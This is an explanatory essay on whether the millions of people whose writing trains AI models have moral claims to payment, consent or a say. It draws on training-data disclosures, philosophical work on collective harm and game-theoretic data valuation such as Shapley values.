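# Do Millions of Small Contributions to AI Training Create Moral Claims?

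## What did people contribute, and what might they be owed?

Generative AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from web pages, books, photographs, computer code, forum threads and conversations. Many millions of people made this material, nearly all of them for some other purpose, and the companies that train the models have paid very few of them. Some professional authors and publishers have sued, and others have signed licences. But the question of what people are owed also concerns anyone who has ever answered a stranger on a forum. Does that person have a claim on the company that used the answer, even though the model would have been the same without it?

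*Behind the Curtain*, a column in the American news outlet Axios, told readers, "You could easily live without AI. But AI wouldn't exist without you." The second sentence is true if "you" means everybody but false if it means the person reading, and much of the dispute about contributors is about what follows from that difference.

### From examples to numbers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text to predict what comes next. Training sets the parameters. The developer's software first splits the training text into tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. It then runs a passage through the model, compares each prediction with the token the author wrote, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.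 It repeats this across the whole collection of text, making trillions of predictions. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls this stage pre-training and compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. In post-training, people write sample answers or rate the model's attempts, and the parameters are adjusted further so that the model tends to produce the kind of answers they prefer.

During training, a contributor's text makes a series of small changes to the model's parameters, which billions of other texts also change. No parameter belongs to any one contributor, and once training ends, the developer can run the model without the text.

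*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) bears on how much of one person's writing could survive training. The study trained hundreds of small models, some of them on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it, and the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the models memorised specifics until they reached their capacity, then relied more on general patterns that apply to many texts.

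That result allows a rough estimate of how much a model could store from one contribution. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its larger model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about a sixth of a bit per token. A 300-word forum answer, or about 400 tokens, would get about 70 bits, roughly what a computer needs to store nine letters. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it applies a finding about models of at most 1.5 billion parameters to one a thousand times larger. Morris and colleagues also extrapolate that, for most modern language models, nobody can reliably tell whether an average item was in the training data.

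Models do not retain all texts equally, though. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers got four commercial models to reproduce long parts of copyrighted books almost word for word. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and Anthropic says that removing repeated passages before training helps to reduce this risk. The company's statement that models "do not store text like a database" fairly describes the mechanism, but some text still survives. A novelist whose book a model has memorised can point to her own sentences in the output, but someone who wrote a forum answer almost never can, which makes the forum writer's claim the harder case.

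### Who contributed

Outsiders now know more about the sources of training data because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public web pages, private material from partners, people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and work that experienced professionals produced for training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also lists printed texts that the company acquired. The people who contributed this material are in very different positions.

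Some contributors did commissioned or professional work. Firms like Mercor, which has annual revenue of about $450 million, find experts to write training material for an hourly fee. Journalists, novelists and researchers wrote for readers, and AI developers later became a second market for their work, usually through the publisher. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) examined 24 major data deals and found that 7 pay the original creators. HarperCollins licenses books at $5,000 a title and splits the money equally with the author. News Corp gets more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, and its journalists get no share. At *Le Monde*, a union won the journalists 25%. Most deals are private, so the count covers only what companies and the press have disclosed.

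Volunteers wrote Wikipedia, much of the world's open-source code and the answers on sites like Stack Exchange. Their share of the training data varies greatly with who compiles it and for what stage of training, and developers can seek out a source even if it makes up very little of the total. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose developers published their full recipe, puts Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks at 0.04% of the main training mix and code from the hosting site GitHub at 6.89%, though companies publish code there too. A much smaller mix in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), selected for quality, is 7% Wikipedia and 2% Stack Exchange.

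Casual posts, such as comments, reviews, holiday photographs and rants, are mixed in with company sales pages and other material in the web pages that make up 76.1% of the *Olmo 3* mix. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for what Reddit's users wrote, and the users get nothing from the deal. Casual posts also reach models in rewritten form. The Olmo team turned Reddit posts into some 100 million documents of quiz-style questions and answers, which make up 5.9% of the mix for a later stage of training. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens of "synthetic" text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing material from the web. Rewriting removes a poster's wording before training begins but keeps what she knew, so this kind of synthetic data still depends largely on contributors, though it makes them harder to see.

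Recorded behaviour differs from the other contributions because people did not set out to publish anything. They asked a chatbot for help or clicked a thumbs-down. Anthropic trains on the chats and coding sessions of users who allow it, and on feedback that users send. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT and Codex sessions, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Maynard compares several filings in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and finds that Meta and xAI also report using user data. In return, these contributors got a free or cheap service on terms that the company wrote.

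### How small is one share?

The official summaries are too imprecise to help much here. OpenAI and Anthropic both report "more than 10 trillion" text tokens and more than a billion images. Maynard points out that the top band has no upper limit, so a small open model with three billion parameters falls in the same band as Grok 4.5. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a register from a research lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but for which the lab could not find any. DeepSeek's exact figure of 33 trillion tokens makes a better denominator.

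The 400-token forum answer is about one part in 80 billion of that total. Someone who has posted a million words over twenty years accounts for about one part in 25 million.

Developers discard some text and repeat some, whereas both fractions assume that they use every word once. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for things like spam, length and language removed 85% of them, and removing duplicates cut three quarters of the rest. About one in eighty of the original documents reached the final mix, in which the team repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. For most of the original pages, the true fraction is therefore zero. If a contributor is someone whose material helped to train a model, a person whose page a developer copied and discarded is not one, though she may still object to the copying.

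### What a moral claim is

A person or group has a moral claim when someone in particular owes them something, so that withholding it wrongs them, whether or not they have a legal right to it. This definition deliberately excludes two things that people often confuse with moral claims.

A moral claim is different from a legal right. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses legal liability, ethics and public opinion separately, and its examples show why that is sensible. European copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved the right in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one, and a plain sentence on a profile page may not qualify. In the United States, a court has allowed artists to proceed with a claim that the image-model developer Stability AI infringed their copyright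 by copying their pictures for training. If training on an illustrator's drawings without asking wrongs her, it wrongs her in both places, whatever the local law. A legal right may also do little for the person who holds it. According to the note, when a European user demands deletion, the firm erases the personal data she gave it but leaves the trained model unchanged. Public opinion is also different from a moral claim. The practice is unpopular, and the note treats creators' revulsion as a reason to grant them a legal right, but people can feel wronged when they haven't been.

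Some reasons for sharing AI wealth don't depend on what anyone contributed. Axios reports that some AI leaders, notably Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, want the public to benefit if AI makes a few companies enormously rich, perhaps through a guaranteed income or higher taxes. There may be excellent reasons for that, but they apply equally to someone who has never been online and someone who spent a decade editing Wikipedia. If the money were owed for contributions and never came, a contributor would have a complaint against the developer that used her work, which her neighbour who wrote nothing would not share.

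In a speech that Axios quotes, President Trump objected that AI companies cannot be expected to negotiate a contract for everything they use to train a model. His objection is about how hard it would be to pay contributors, who could still be owed something.

Contributors might claim payment, consent or a say. A claim to payment is a claim to money, or something else of value, in return for the use of their contributions. A claim to consent means that the developer should have asked first, and paying afterwards does not satisfy it. A claim to a say is a claim to take part in decisions about how AI is built and governed, which continue long after training ends. Contributors can get some of these without the others. An expert paid by the hour agreed to the work and received a fee, but has no more say in the company than any other supplier. A chatbot user who chose to allow training on her chats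 has consented, at least formally. Most forum posters were never asked. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their crawlers respect robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website, but the site's owner writes that file, not the people who post there.

### Four things that may be negligible

People who call a contribution negligible may be referring to its effect on the model, the burden on the contributor, the effect of withholding it, or the payment due for it. These are separate quantities, but they are easy to confuse because all four usually look tiny.

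Suppose that a programmer spends a weekend working out why an obscure piece of software keeps crashing, and posts the fix on a forum in 300 words. Years later a developer trains a model on the post. Its effect on the model as a whole is tiny, too small to show up in any general test of the model's ability (though methods for estimating a single item's influence do exist), but the work behind it took a weekend. The training itself took nothing more from her, since the post is still there and she had already done the work. Any account of what contributors gave up therefore needs to distinguish the effort of making something from the burden of having someone else use it.

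If she had instead known the fix already and typed it out in two minutes, and no other page on the web had it, her effort would be trivial. But a user who asked the model about that crash might get the right answer because of her post, so her effect on that one question would be large.

In a different version of the case, another user would have posted the same fix that evening if she had not. The model still learned it from her, but withholding it would have had no effect, because the model would have learned it from the other user. Withholding can also cause a real loss to people, even if the model as a whole would barely change. If her post is the only source and she takes it down to keep it from crawlers, human readers lose it too, and the next person with the crash spends a weekend working it out.

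The payment due depends on the rule for paying. If a developer divided a billion dollars equally among 33 trillion tokens, the post would earn a little over one cent. At the HarperCollins rate, assuming a book of 100,000 words, 300 words would earn $15 before the split with the publisher. Nobody could pay that rate for all 33 trillion tokens, which would cost more than $1.2 trillion. The post has the same effect on the model under either rule. If the developer had hired the programmer to write those 300 words for an agreed fee, it would owe her the whole fee even if it then filtered out the text and the text had no effect on the model.

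Someone who argues that the developer owes the programmer nothing, because the model would have been the same without her post, infers what she is owed from the effect of withholding the post, without considering her weekend of work. The hired writer's fee shows that this inference needs a further premise, that what a person is owed depends on the difference that person makes.

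## Can a contribution matter if it makes no difference?

The case against paying the programmer rests on the no-difference argument, which holds that an act has no moral weight if the outcome would have been the same without it. People mostly use it to excuse themselves. A driver says that one car trip won't change the climate, and a nonvoter says that one vote wouldn't have changed the result. Philosophers have examined whether these excuses succeed since the 1970s, so most of their examples concern people who could each do a little harm or a little good. A contributor to AI training is in a different position because someone else has already used what she made.

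### Beans and switches

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover tested the argument in a 1975 paper with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The following week they have scruples about doing it again, until they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that the pleasure of eating one bean is too small for anyone to detect. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as they did the week before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

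Each bandit ate 100 beans on both visits. Glover concluded that when many undetectable contributions add up to a harm that people can detect, each one counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. He called this the Principle of Divisibility. The village lost a hundred lunches, so each of the hundred bandits is responsible for one. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, explains that Glover had in mind harms that build up gradually, as pollution does. An election is different because it has a sharp threshold for winning, and votes beyond it add nothing.

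Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, adapted the beans case to pain. In what he called the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. In the second version, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit called these men the Harmless Torturers and thought that each of them acts as wrongly as he did before, though it is harder to say why.

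### Parfit's moral mathematics

Parfit traced the excuse to several mistakes, one of which is to ignore small chances. Suppose that a voter in a large marginal state has a chance of one in 100 million of deciding an American presidential election, which is the estimate he used, and that the better candidate would bring each of 200 million Americans an average benefit of *b*. The expected benefit of the vote is the total benefit multiplied by the chance of producing it:

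200 million × *b* ÷ 100 million = 2*b*

An altruist therefore has reason to vote if *b* is more than half the burden that voting places on her and others. The chance that her vote decides the election is tiny, but the number of people who would benefit is large enough to roughly offset that.

A second mistake is to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. Suppose a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, in pain from thirst, and a thousand people nearby have a pint of water each. They can pour it into a cart, from which the men will drink equal shares. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. With 100 pints in the cart, each man gets a tenth of a pint. If his pain could not lessen without his noticing, adding the 101st pint would not lessen it, nor would adding the 102nd, and so on up to the 1,000th. A whole pint would then relieve him no more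 than a tenth of a pint does, which is absurd.

Parfit's solution was to accept that pain can lessen by amounts too small to notice. Someone who rejects that must deny that "at least as bad as" is transitive, and so must admit that several acts can together relieve a man's pain even though none of them relieves it at all. Either way, an act's effects can matter even if nobody perceives them.

The remaining mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, neither person made a difference to whether he died. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, and right because it belongs to a set that together benefit someone. He preferred to condemn the thousand Harmless Torturers on this ground because it was less controversial. Many people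 he knew saw nothing wrong in a lone torturer pressing the button once when the victims were already in pain from natural causes, but they could still condemn the thousand for what they did together.

Parfit changed his mind four years later. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he labelled very rough and never finished, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to sets of acts. The case of the two gunmen no longer seemed to require it. If neither knew about the other, each expected to kill a man, and that was enough to make his act wrong. If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because he made the other more likely to fire. Parfit also asked how it could matter to the case of the lone torturer whether other torturers or a flash of lightning had half-primed the machines.

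The draft also sketches two more general objections. First, deciding who belongs to the set requires a test, and in many cases the only workable one is whether a person's own act has some real effect, however small. But then that effect already explains why the act matters. Second, an equal share of the total measures what a person did only when each further act does as much as the average one. Where further acts do less and less, Parfit thought the marginal effect should count. That makes his revised view demanding for contributors, since it ties the importance of what a person did to the difference she made.

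### Thresholds and buffers

In everyday cases, a single act often seems to have no effect at all, not even an imperceptible one. For example, buying one chicken doesn't seem to cause a farm to raise another, because the butcher doesn't respond to single sales. Kagan (2011) replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the butcher must respond to some number of sales. Suppose he orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Then 24 out of every 25 purchases have no effect, and one causes 25 more birds to suffer. A shopper who doesn't know how many have been sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next one, so her expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a chicken after every sale. More generally, if *n* such acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, the expected value of each is (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative whenever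 the harm is greater than the good.

Kagan saw that this calculation works only if some act triggers a change in the outcome. If the torturers' victim feels the same at every step, no torturer has any chance of hurting him, so the expected harm is zero. Kagan went on to argue that all the troubling cases do involve triggers.

The sum also assumes that the shopper is as likely as anyone to be the trigger. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagined a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the 18,001st sale would trigger 5,000 extra shirts. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that sale, but given his sales record, the chance is far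 smaller. Budolfson calls the gap between normal sales and the trigger a buffer, which can be small as long as it is reliable. He thinks that real supply chains are full of buffers. For example, American ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, even if the price of beef changes slightly.

Alastair Norcross, whom Budolfson criticises, maintains that such attacks fail even against the particular calculations he and Kagan offered. Chappell (2021), in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, goes further and denies that there is a problem to solve. Chappell argues that if a large change affects a system, and a large change is just many small ones, then some small change must have affected it too. Those who say the system "isn't sensitive" to small changes overlook this. Chappell thinks that other supposed counterexamples depend on vague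 words. Nobody can say exactly when a fish population stops being "healthy", but the number of fish falls by definite steps, and each step may make things slightly worse. The paper's other three fallacies are treating a tiny chance as no chance, generalising from the first small step to all the later ones, and treating an unpredictable threshold as no threshold.

Chappell's argument is hard to reject, at least where the harm itself comes in degrees. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* makes the opposing case that, without a sharp cutoff, there may be no fact about whether one contribution played any causal part. But even if Chappell's argument succeeds, it shows only that somebody's act makes a difference. Richard's customers can accept it and still know that none of them made a difference this month.

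### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, accepts that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that others have a chance too small to matter in practice. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she adds that expected value is a poor guide to action even if the chances are large enough to count. If a heavy polluter's weekly pleasure drive is wrong by this measure, so is the one long drive that someone who otherwise pollutes little takes to go hiking, as long as the emissions and the enjoyment are the same.

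Nefsky's own solution, in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), is to reject an assumption that both sides share. She argues that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Many people who voted for Hillary Clinton, she suggests, would have seen their vote as a small but real step towards electing Clinton, without imagining that it might decide the result. Nefsky thinks they would have been right. Roughly, an act can help if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen because there are too few acts of that kind.

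Nefsky doesn't count every causal contribution as help. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), three people want to feed two starving hikers from a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and the third has only a quarter. The quarter joins the other money in the machine, but it buys nothing, whatever the others put in. Nefsky also compares the water cart with a version in which a reliable machine will fill the cart whatever anybody does. Adding a pint may help in the original story, where the men's relief is still uncertain, but not when the machine guarantees it.

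Other philosophers have tried to do without the idea of help. Christopher Kutz holds that a person takes part in what a group does if she acts intending to do her part in a joint project, and that she then shares in the result whether or not she made a difference. Nefsky objects, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, that pouring in a pint looks like "my part" in relieving thirst only if the pint does something to relieve it. Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren drop the requirement of intention and count anyone who adds to whatever produces the result, such as the water in the cart. But then the owner of the useless quarter is a participant, and someone who adds one drop to the cart participates as fully as someone who adds a pint.

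### One taker and many contributors

Each of Glover's bandits could blame the other ninety-nine, but a developer that trains a model on the work of millions of people gathered all the material itself. A closer comparison would be a single bandit who takes one bean from each of a million villagers' plates. He can't plead that he took almost nothing, since he has a million beans, enough for 10,000 lunches. If he had stayed at home, nobody would have lost a bean. The philosophers above disagree about people whose acts make no difference, so their disagreement doesn't apply to him.

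A developer can't justify taking a million posts by defending each one separately, on the ground that it could have left that one out. The torturers of the Bad Old Days could have said the same about each turn of the switch. If a man turns a switch a thousand times and leaves his victim in agony, nobody thinks he did no wrong because no single turn hurt, since he is responsible for everything he did that day.

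A developer could also make a version of this excuse by pointing to its rivals. If it had not trained on the public web, they would have, so the people who wrote for the web would be no better off. Nefsky discusses a similar example from Bernard Williams, in which George, a chemist, is considering a job in weapons research that someone else will take if he refuses. Many people think that he still has a strong reason to refuse. Even if they are wrong, the excuse is only a partial defense of the developer. It may show that contributors lost nothing because of this company, but the company still got its model by using their work.

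The comparison with bandits is too favorable to contributors in one respect, though, because the villagers lose their beans, whereas a forum post is still on the forum after a developer copies it. Defeating the no-difference argument doesn't show that the copying wronged anyone. The developer can still argue that it deprived nobody of anything or that the posts were public. Whether a million trivial complaints could add up to a serious one is a further question about groups.

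Parfit's water cart is a better model, because there the small contributions do good. Suppose that the driver of the cart sells the water to the wounded men and keeps the money. He can truthfully tell any one of the thousand people who filled it that her pint made no perceptible difference to anybody. He can't say this to the thousand together, since without their water he would have had nothing to sell. If he owed something only to those whose absence somebody would have noticed, he would owe nothing to anyone, however much he earned. (They may have meant the water as a gift to the wounded, which is a different reason for not paying them, and perhaps a reason for not selling it.)

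A rule like the driver's has another problem. Budolfson points out that if the only objection to buying factory-farmed meat were the buyer's own effect, farmers could remove the objection by raising and wasting more animals, because a larger surplus would absorb any one purchase. Similarly, if a developer's debt to each contributor depended on the difference that contributor made, the developer could copy far more than it needed, make every contributor redundant, and owe each of them less. Abundance does lower prices, and a company that had to buy forum posts would pay little for the billionth, but it would be odd if a company could cancel what it owed people by taking from more of them.

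### Who can claim to have helped?

The no-difference argument fails as a defence of the developer's taking as a whole. It may still succeed against a particular contributor, who has to show some connection between her own work and the model. Replies to the argument differ considerably in the support they give her claim.

Parfit's later view supports some claim for the programmer if her post had an effect of its own. A post that reaches the training data nearly always changes the parameters slightly, but not every change is a contribution. Nefsky considers the idea that one car trip might alter the course of a storm, since the atmosphere magnifies tiny disturbances. She answers that the trip is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one. Something similar is probably true of models. A developer that retrained its model without the programmer's post might find small changes in thousands of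 unrelated answers, some better and some worse, and the programmer could hardly take credit for those. Her contribution is how far her post moves the model in a useful direction, which could be close to nothing if thousands of other pages have the same fix.

Expected value is of limited help to her, because Kagan's sum is a guide for people who don't know what their act will do. It gives the shopper a reason not to buy the chicken, but if she turns out to have been the seventh customer of the day, she caused no suffering, even though the expected amount was one chicken's. Likewise, if a model picks up some skill only after training on enough examples, the person whose example brought the total to that threshold made the difference, and the others only had a chance of doing so. That chance might justify an agreement, made in advance, to treat all of them equally, but it doesn't show that each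 of them helped.

Budolfson's buffers exist in training too. If a page had been missing from the Olmo 3 mix, the developers could have filled the gap by repeating another page again or including one that their filters had narrowly rejected. The amount of text would have been the same, so supplying 400 tokens out of trillions cannot support much of a claim. But this kind of buffer cannot replace content that no other page contains. The objection is therefore strong against someone who wrote what many others wrote, but weak against the only person who knew why the software crashed.

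Kutz's definition of participation excludes nearly all forum users, because hardly any of them intended to do their part in building a language model. It best fits the experts whom developers hire to write training material, and developers have already paid them. Wieland and van Oeveren's looser test would include everyone whose text a developer used, but it would treat them all equally, so a person who posted one word would have participated as fully as a person who posted a million.

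Nefsky's account fits the forum user better than any of these. When the programmer posted her fix, years before anyone trained a model on it, it was still undecided whether models would be able to help people with obscure crashes. If people had not written such fixes down, those models might never have appeared, or might have been much worse. So she may have helped even if her post made no difference and she had no thought of helping a model. The account also explains why some people did not help, even though a developer trained on their work. A post that repeats what a hundred thousand pages already say is much like a pint of water for a cart that is certain to be full. But Nefsky developed her account to explain what people have reason to do about outcomes they can still affect, and she does not claim that helping earns anyone a payment.

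A few philosophers would credit even the redundant contributor. Suppose a model learned a fix from the posts of a thousand people, but could have done without any one of them. Tiefensee, in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, draws on J. L. Mackie's analysis of causation. On that analysis, a cause need only be a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the effect, even if other sets would also have been enough. Each of the thousand posts could meet that test. Katz similarly argues that a single purchase helps cause a company's wrongdoing, however many other customers the company has. Alvin Goldman holds that every vote for the winning party helps cause its victory and earns the voter some moral credit, even when the party has votes to spare.

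In *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), Chappell accepts that such votes are causal contributions but wonders why they should matter morally. This is a good doubt when a person is deciding whether to post her fix, because if the world will be the same either way, the effects give her no reason to post it. The doubt has less force once a developer has trained a model on her post, because the model learned the fix from her, even if someone else might have posted it.

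## How is the value of one person's data measured?

Even if a model learned a fix from the programmer's post, the post's value to the model still has to be measured. Computer scientists who work on data valuation try to do this, mostly with methods from game theory, where the original problem was how people who earn something together should divide it.

These methods usually start by assigning a value to each possible group of contributors. The value *v*(*S*) of a group *S* is the score a model would get on a chosen test if the developer trained it only on that group's data. The difficulty is deriving one member's value from these group values.

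### Leaving one person out

The obvious approach is to take one contributor away and see what happens. If *N* is the group of all contributors, the leave-one-out value of contributor *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

This is the quantity that the no-difference argument relies on.

Suppose the programmer and another person have posted identical documents containing her fix, and knowing the fix adds 1 to the model's score. If the developer removes either copy, the model still learns the fix from the other, so each person's leave-one-out value is zero. But removing both copies would lower the score by 1. The same problem arises with Parfit's two gunmen.

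Leave-one-out values can also add up to more than the total value. If one person posted the diagnosis and another posted the command that fixes the problem, and neither post is useful alone, removing either one loses the full value of 1, so their leave-one-out values add up to 2.

### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule that avoids both results. Suppose contributors join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for whatever she adds when she joins. A contributor's Shapley value is her average credit over all possible orders. With two identical documents, the first contributor to join gets 1 and the second gets 0, so each averages a half. With the diagnosis and the command, the second gets 1 and the first gets 0, so each still averages a half.

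For *n* contributors, the formula is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here φ(*i*) is the Shapley value of contributor *i*, and Σ means summing over every group *S* without her, including the empty group. The last bracket is her marginal contribution to *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before her. All *n* people can arrive in *n*! orders, the |*S*| people before her in |*S*|! orders, and the people after her in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders.

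Shapley's rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributors' values add up to *v*(*N*) minus the value of having no data at all, so nothing is left over.
- Symmetry: two people who would add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of scores on two tests, a person's value is the sum of her values on each.

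Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that only Shapley's rule satisfies all four axioms, which explains much of its appeal. Leave-one-out satisfies every axiom except efficiency. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, treat both rules as weighted averages of marginal contributions. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the group containing everybody else, whereas Shapley's rule weights every size of group equally. A third rule, the Banzhaf value, weights every group equally, so it depends mostly on groups with about half the contributors, which are the most numerous.

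### A million contributors and a developer

Suppose that a million people contribute equally, and that a model trained on the data of *k* of them is worth √*k*. The full model is then worth 1,000. The first person to join adds 1, the hundredth adds about 0.05 and the last adds about 0.0005. If everyone received only what the last person adds, the contributors would get 500 in total, half of what the model is worth. The Shapley value gives each person 0.001, because the contributors are all alike and their values must add up to 1,000. The Banzhaf rule would give them about 0.0007 each, or 707 in total.

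Parfit's later view, that the marginal effect is what counts when each further act adds less than the one before, supports the figure of 0.0005. The Shapley figure is higher because it also credits each person with what she would have added to much smaller models, which nobody ever trained. Half of her Shapley value comes from orderings in which she is among the first quarter of contributors to be added. A defender of Shapley can reply that there is no reason to treat each of the million contributors as the last one either, since nobody actually is.

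The calculation so far leaves out the developer, so the contributors get everything. We can add one developer, without whom the data is worth nothing. A developer who arrives after a fraction *x* of the contributors adds 1,000 × √*x*, and the average of √*x* between 0 and 1 is two-thirds. The developer therefore gets about 667, and the contributors share the other 333.

Suppose instead that there are ten developers, any of which could train the model, and that a second developer adds nothing. In any order of arrival, only the first developer gets credit, and on average that developer arrives after just one-eleventh of the contributors. The ten developers then get about 270 between them, and the contributors get about 730. The contributors get more than twice as much as before for the same writing, because the developer has become easier to replace. That is one reason to doubt that the Shapley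 value measures what anyone deserves.

The square root is only an illustration, and a different assumption can make each share shrink much faster. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) examined how fast in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*. They kept one owner's dataset fixed, added more and more owners drawn at random from the same population, and assumed that the score depends smoothly on the mix of data and not on its quantity. With *I* owners, the fixed owner's value comes close to

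(her amount of data ÷ the average amount) × *c* × (log *I* ÷ *I*)

where *c* measures how her data differs from everyone else's in ways that affect the score. With a million owners, the last factor is about 0.000014. If her data is typical, *c* is zero and her value is smaller still, and if her data makes the mix worse, *c* is negative. Real language models do improve with more text of the same kind, so the formula is probably too harsh on typical contributors. But it gives a precise form to the earlier suspicion that someone who wrote what many others wrote has a weak claim.

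### From the formula to a trained model

Calculating the Shapley value exactly means training a model for every possible group of contributors. Thirty contributors can form about a billion groups, and for a million contributors the number of groups has 301,030 digits.

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the Shapley value to training data in 2019 and estimated it from random samples. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software shuffles the data, adds one item at a time and records how much each addition improves the model. Once further items make a negligible difference, it stops and counts the rest as zero. It repeats this with new shuffles and averages the results for each item.

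Stopping early saves a lot of computing but works badly for millions of tiny contributions. In the square-root example, software that stopped after 10,000 people, when each new person was adding only 0.005, would have accounted for 100 of the total value of 1,000. It would have counted the other 900 as nothing, which repeats the no-difference argument.

Sampling without stopping early is hardly more practical. Tamine and colleagues show that the number of samples is certain to be enough only if it grows much faster than *I*² ÷ (log *I*)², where *I* is the number of data owners. For a million owners, that formula gives about five billion, and each sample compares a model trained with one owner's data to a model trained without it. The bound is for the worst case, and in their simulation the error fell faster than it implies. But the simulation had at most 3,500 owners, whose data points were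 lists of 30 numbers, and it didn't involve training a language model.

Other researchers reduce the computation by valuing a few large sources instead of many people. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 64 random orders of whole data sources and a simple text classifier as a stand-in for the language model. The researchers acknowledge that sources might rank differently for the real model. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) studied the stage of training that uses people's preferences between answers. It proved that, if training on each source reaches its exact optimum, the sources' effects on the model can be added together. The developer could then calculate any group's effect from models trained on one source each. Ten sources would need ten training runs instead of 1,023,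 though an exact calculation would still have to score every combination.

### Credit from a single training run

Wang and colleagues avoided retraining altogether. At each step of training, the software already calculates the direction in which a text pushes the model's parameters. It can also calculate the direction that would improve the model's predictions on a test text. If the two directions agree, the training text helped at that step, and if they oppose each other, it did harm. To a first approximation, the improvement due to text *z* at one step is

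η × *g*(*z*) · *g*(test)

where η is the size of the step, *g* is the push from each text (its gradient), and the dot measures how far the two pushes line up. At this level of approximation the effects of different texts simply add up, so there is no need to average over orders. The software adds up each text's credit over the whole run. A more accurate version corrects for the other texts in the same step, so that copies processed together share the credit.

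Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The basic version took little longer than ordinary training, and the corrected version took about twice as long. The basic version's estimates of the effect of a single training step were generally within 10% of the true effect, and the corrected version's were within 4%. About 16% of the training texts got negative values. When the researchers removed those texts and retrained the model, it reached the same performance in about a quarter fewer steps, which suggests that the values reflected real differences in how much the texts helped training.

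In another test, Wang and colleagues had a language model write new texts on the same topic as a training text but in different words. Out of about 320,000 training texts, the original ranked around 142nd in how much it helped predict the new ones, while a program that matches words ranked it around 20,900th. They conclude that creators should be paid even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The result supports the idea that people contribute more than their wording, but a further moral argument is needed to show that they should be paid.

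This method also measures something different: each text's effect on the model as it stood when the software read that text. It therefore avoids the hypothetical models, trained on smaller collections, that much of the ordinary Shapley value depends on. But it also makes a person's credit depend on when the software read her work. On a test of mathematical text, general web pages helped in the first few steps, then did harm, and eventually had almost no effect.

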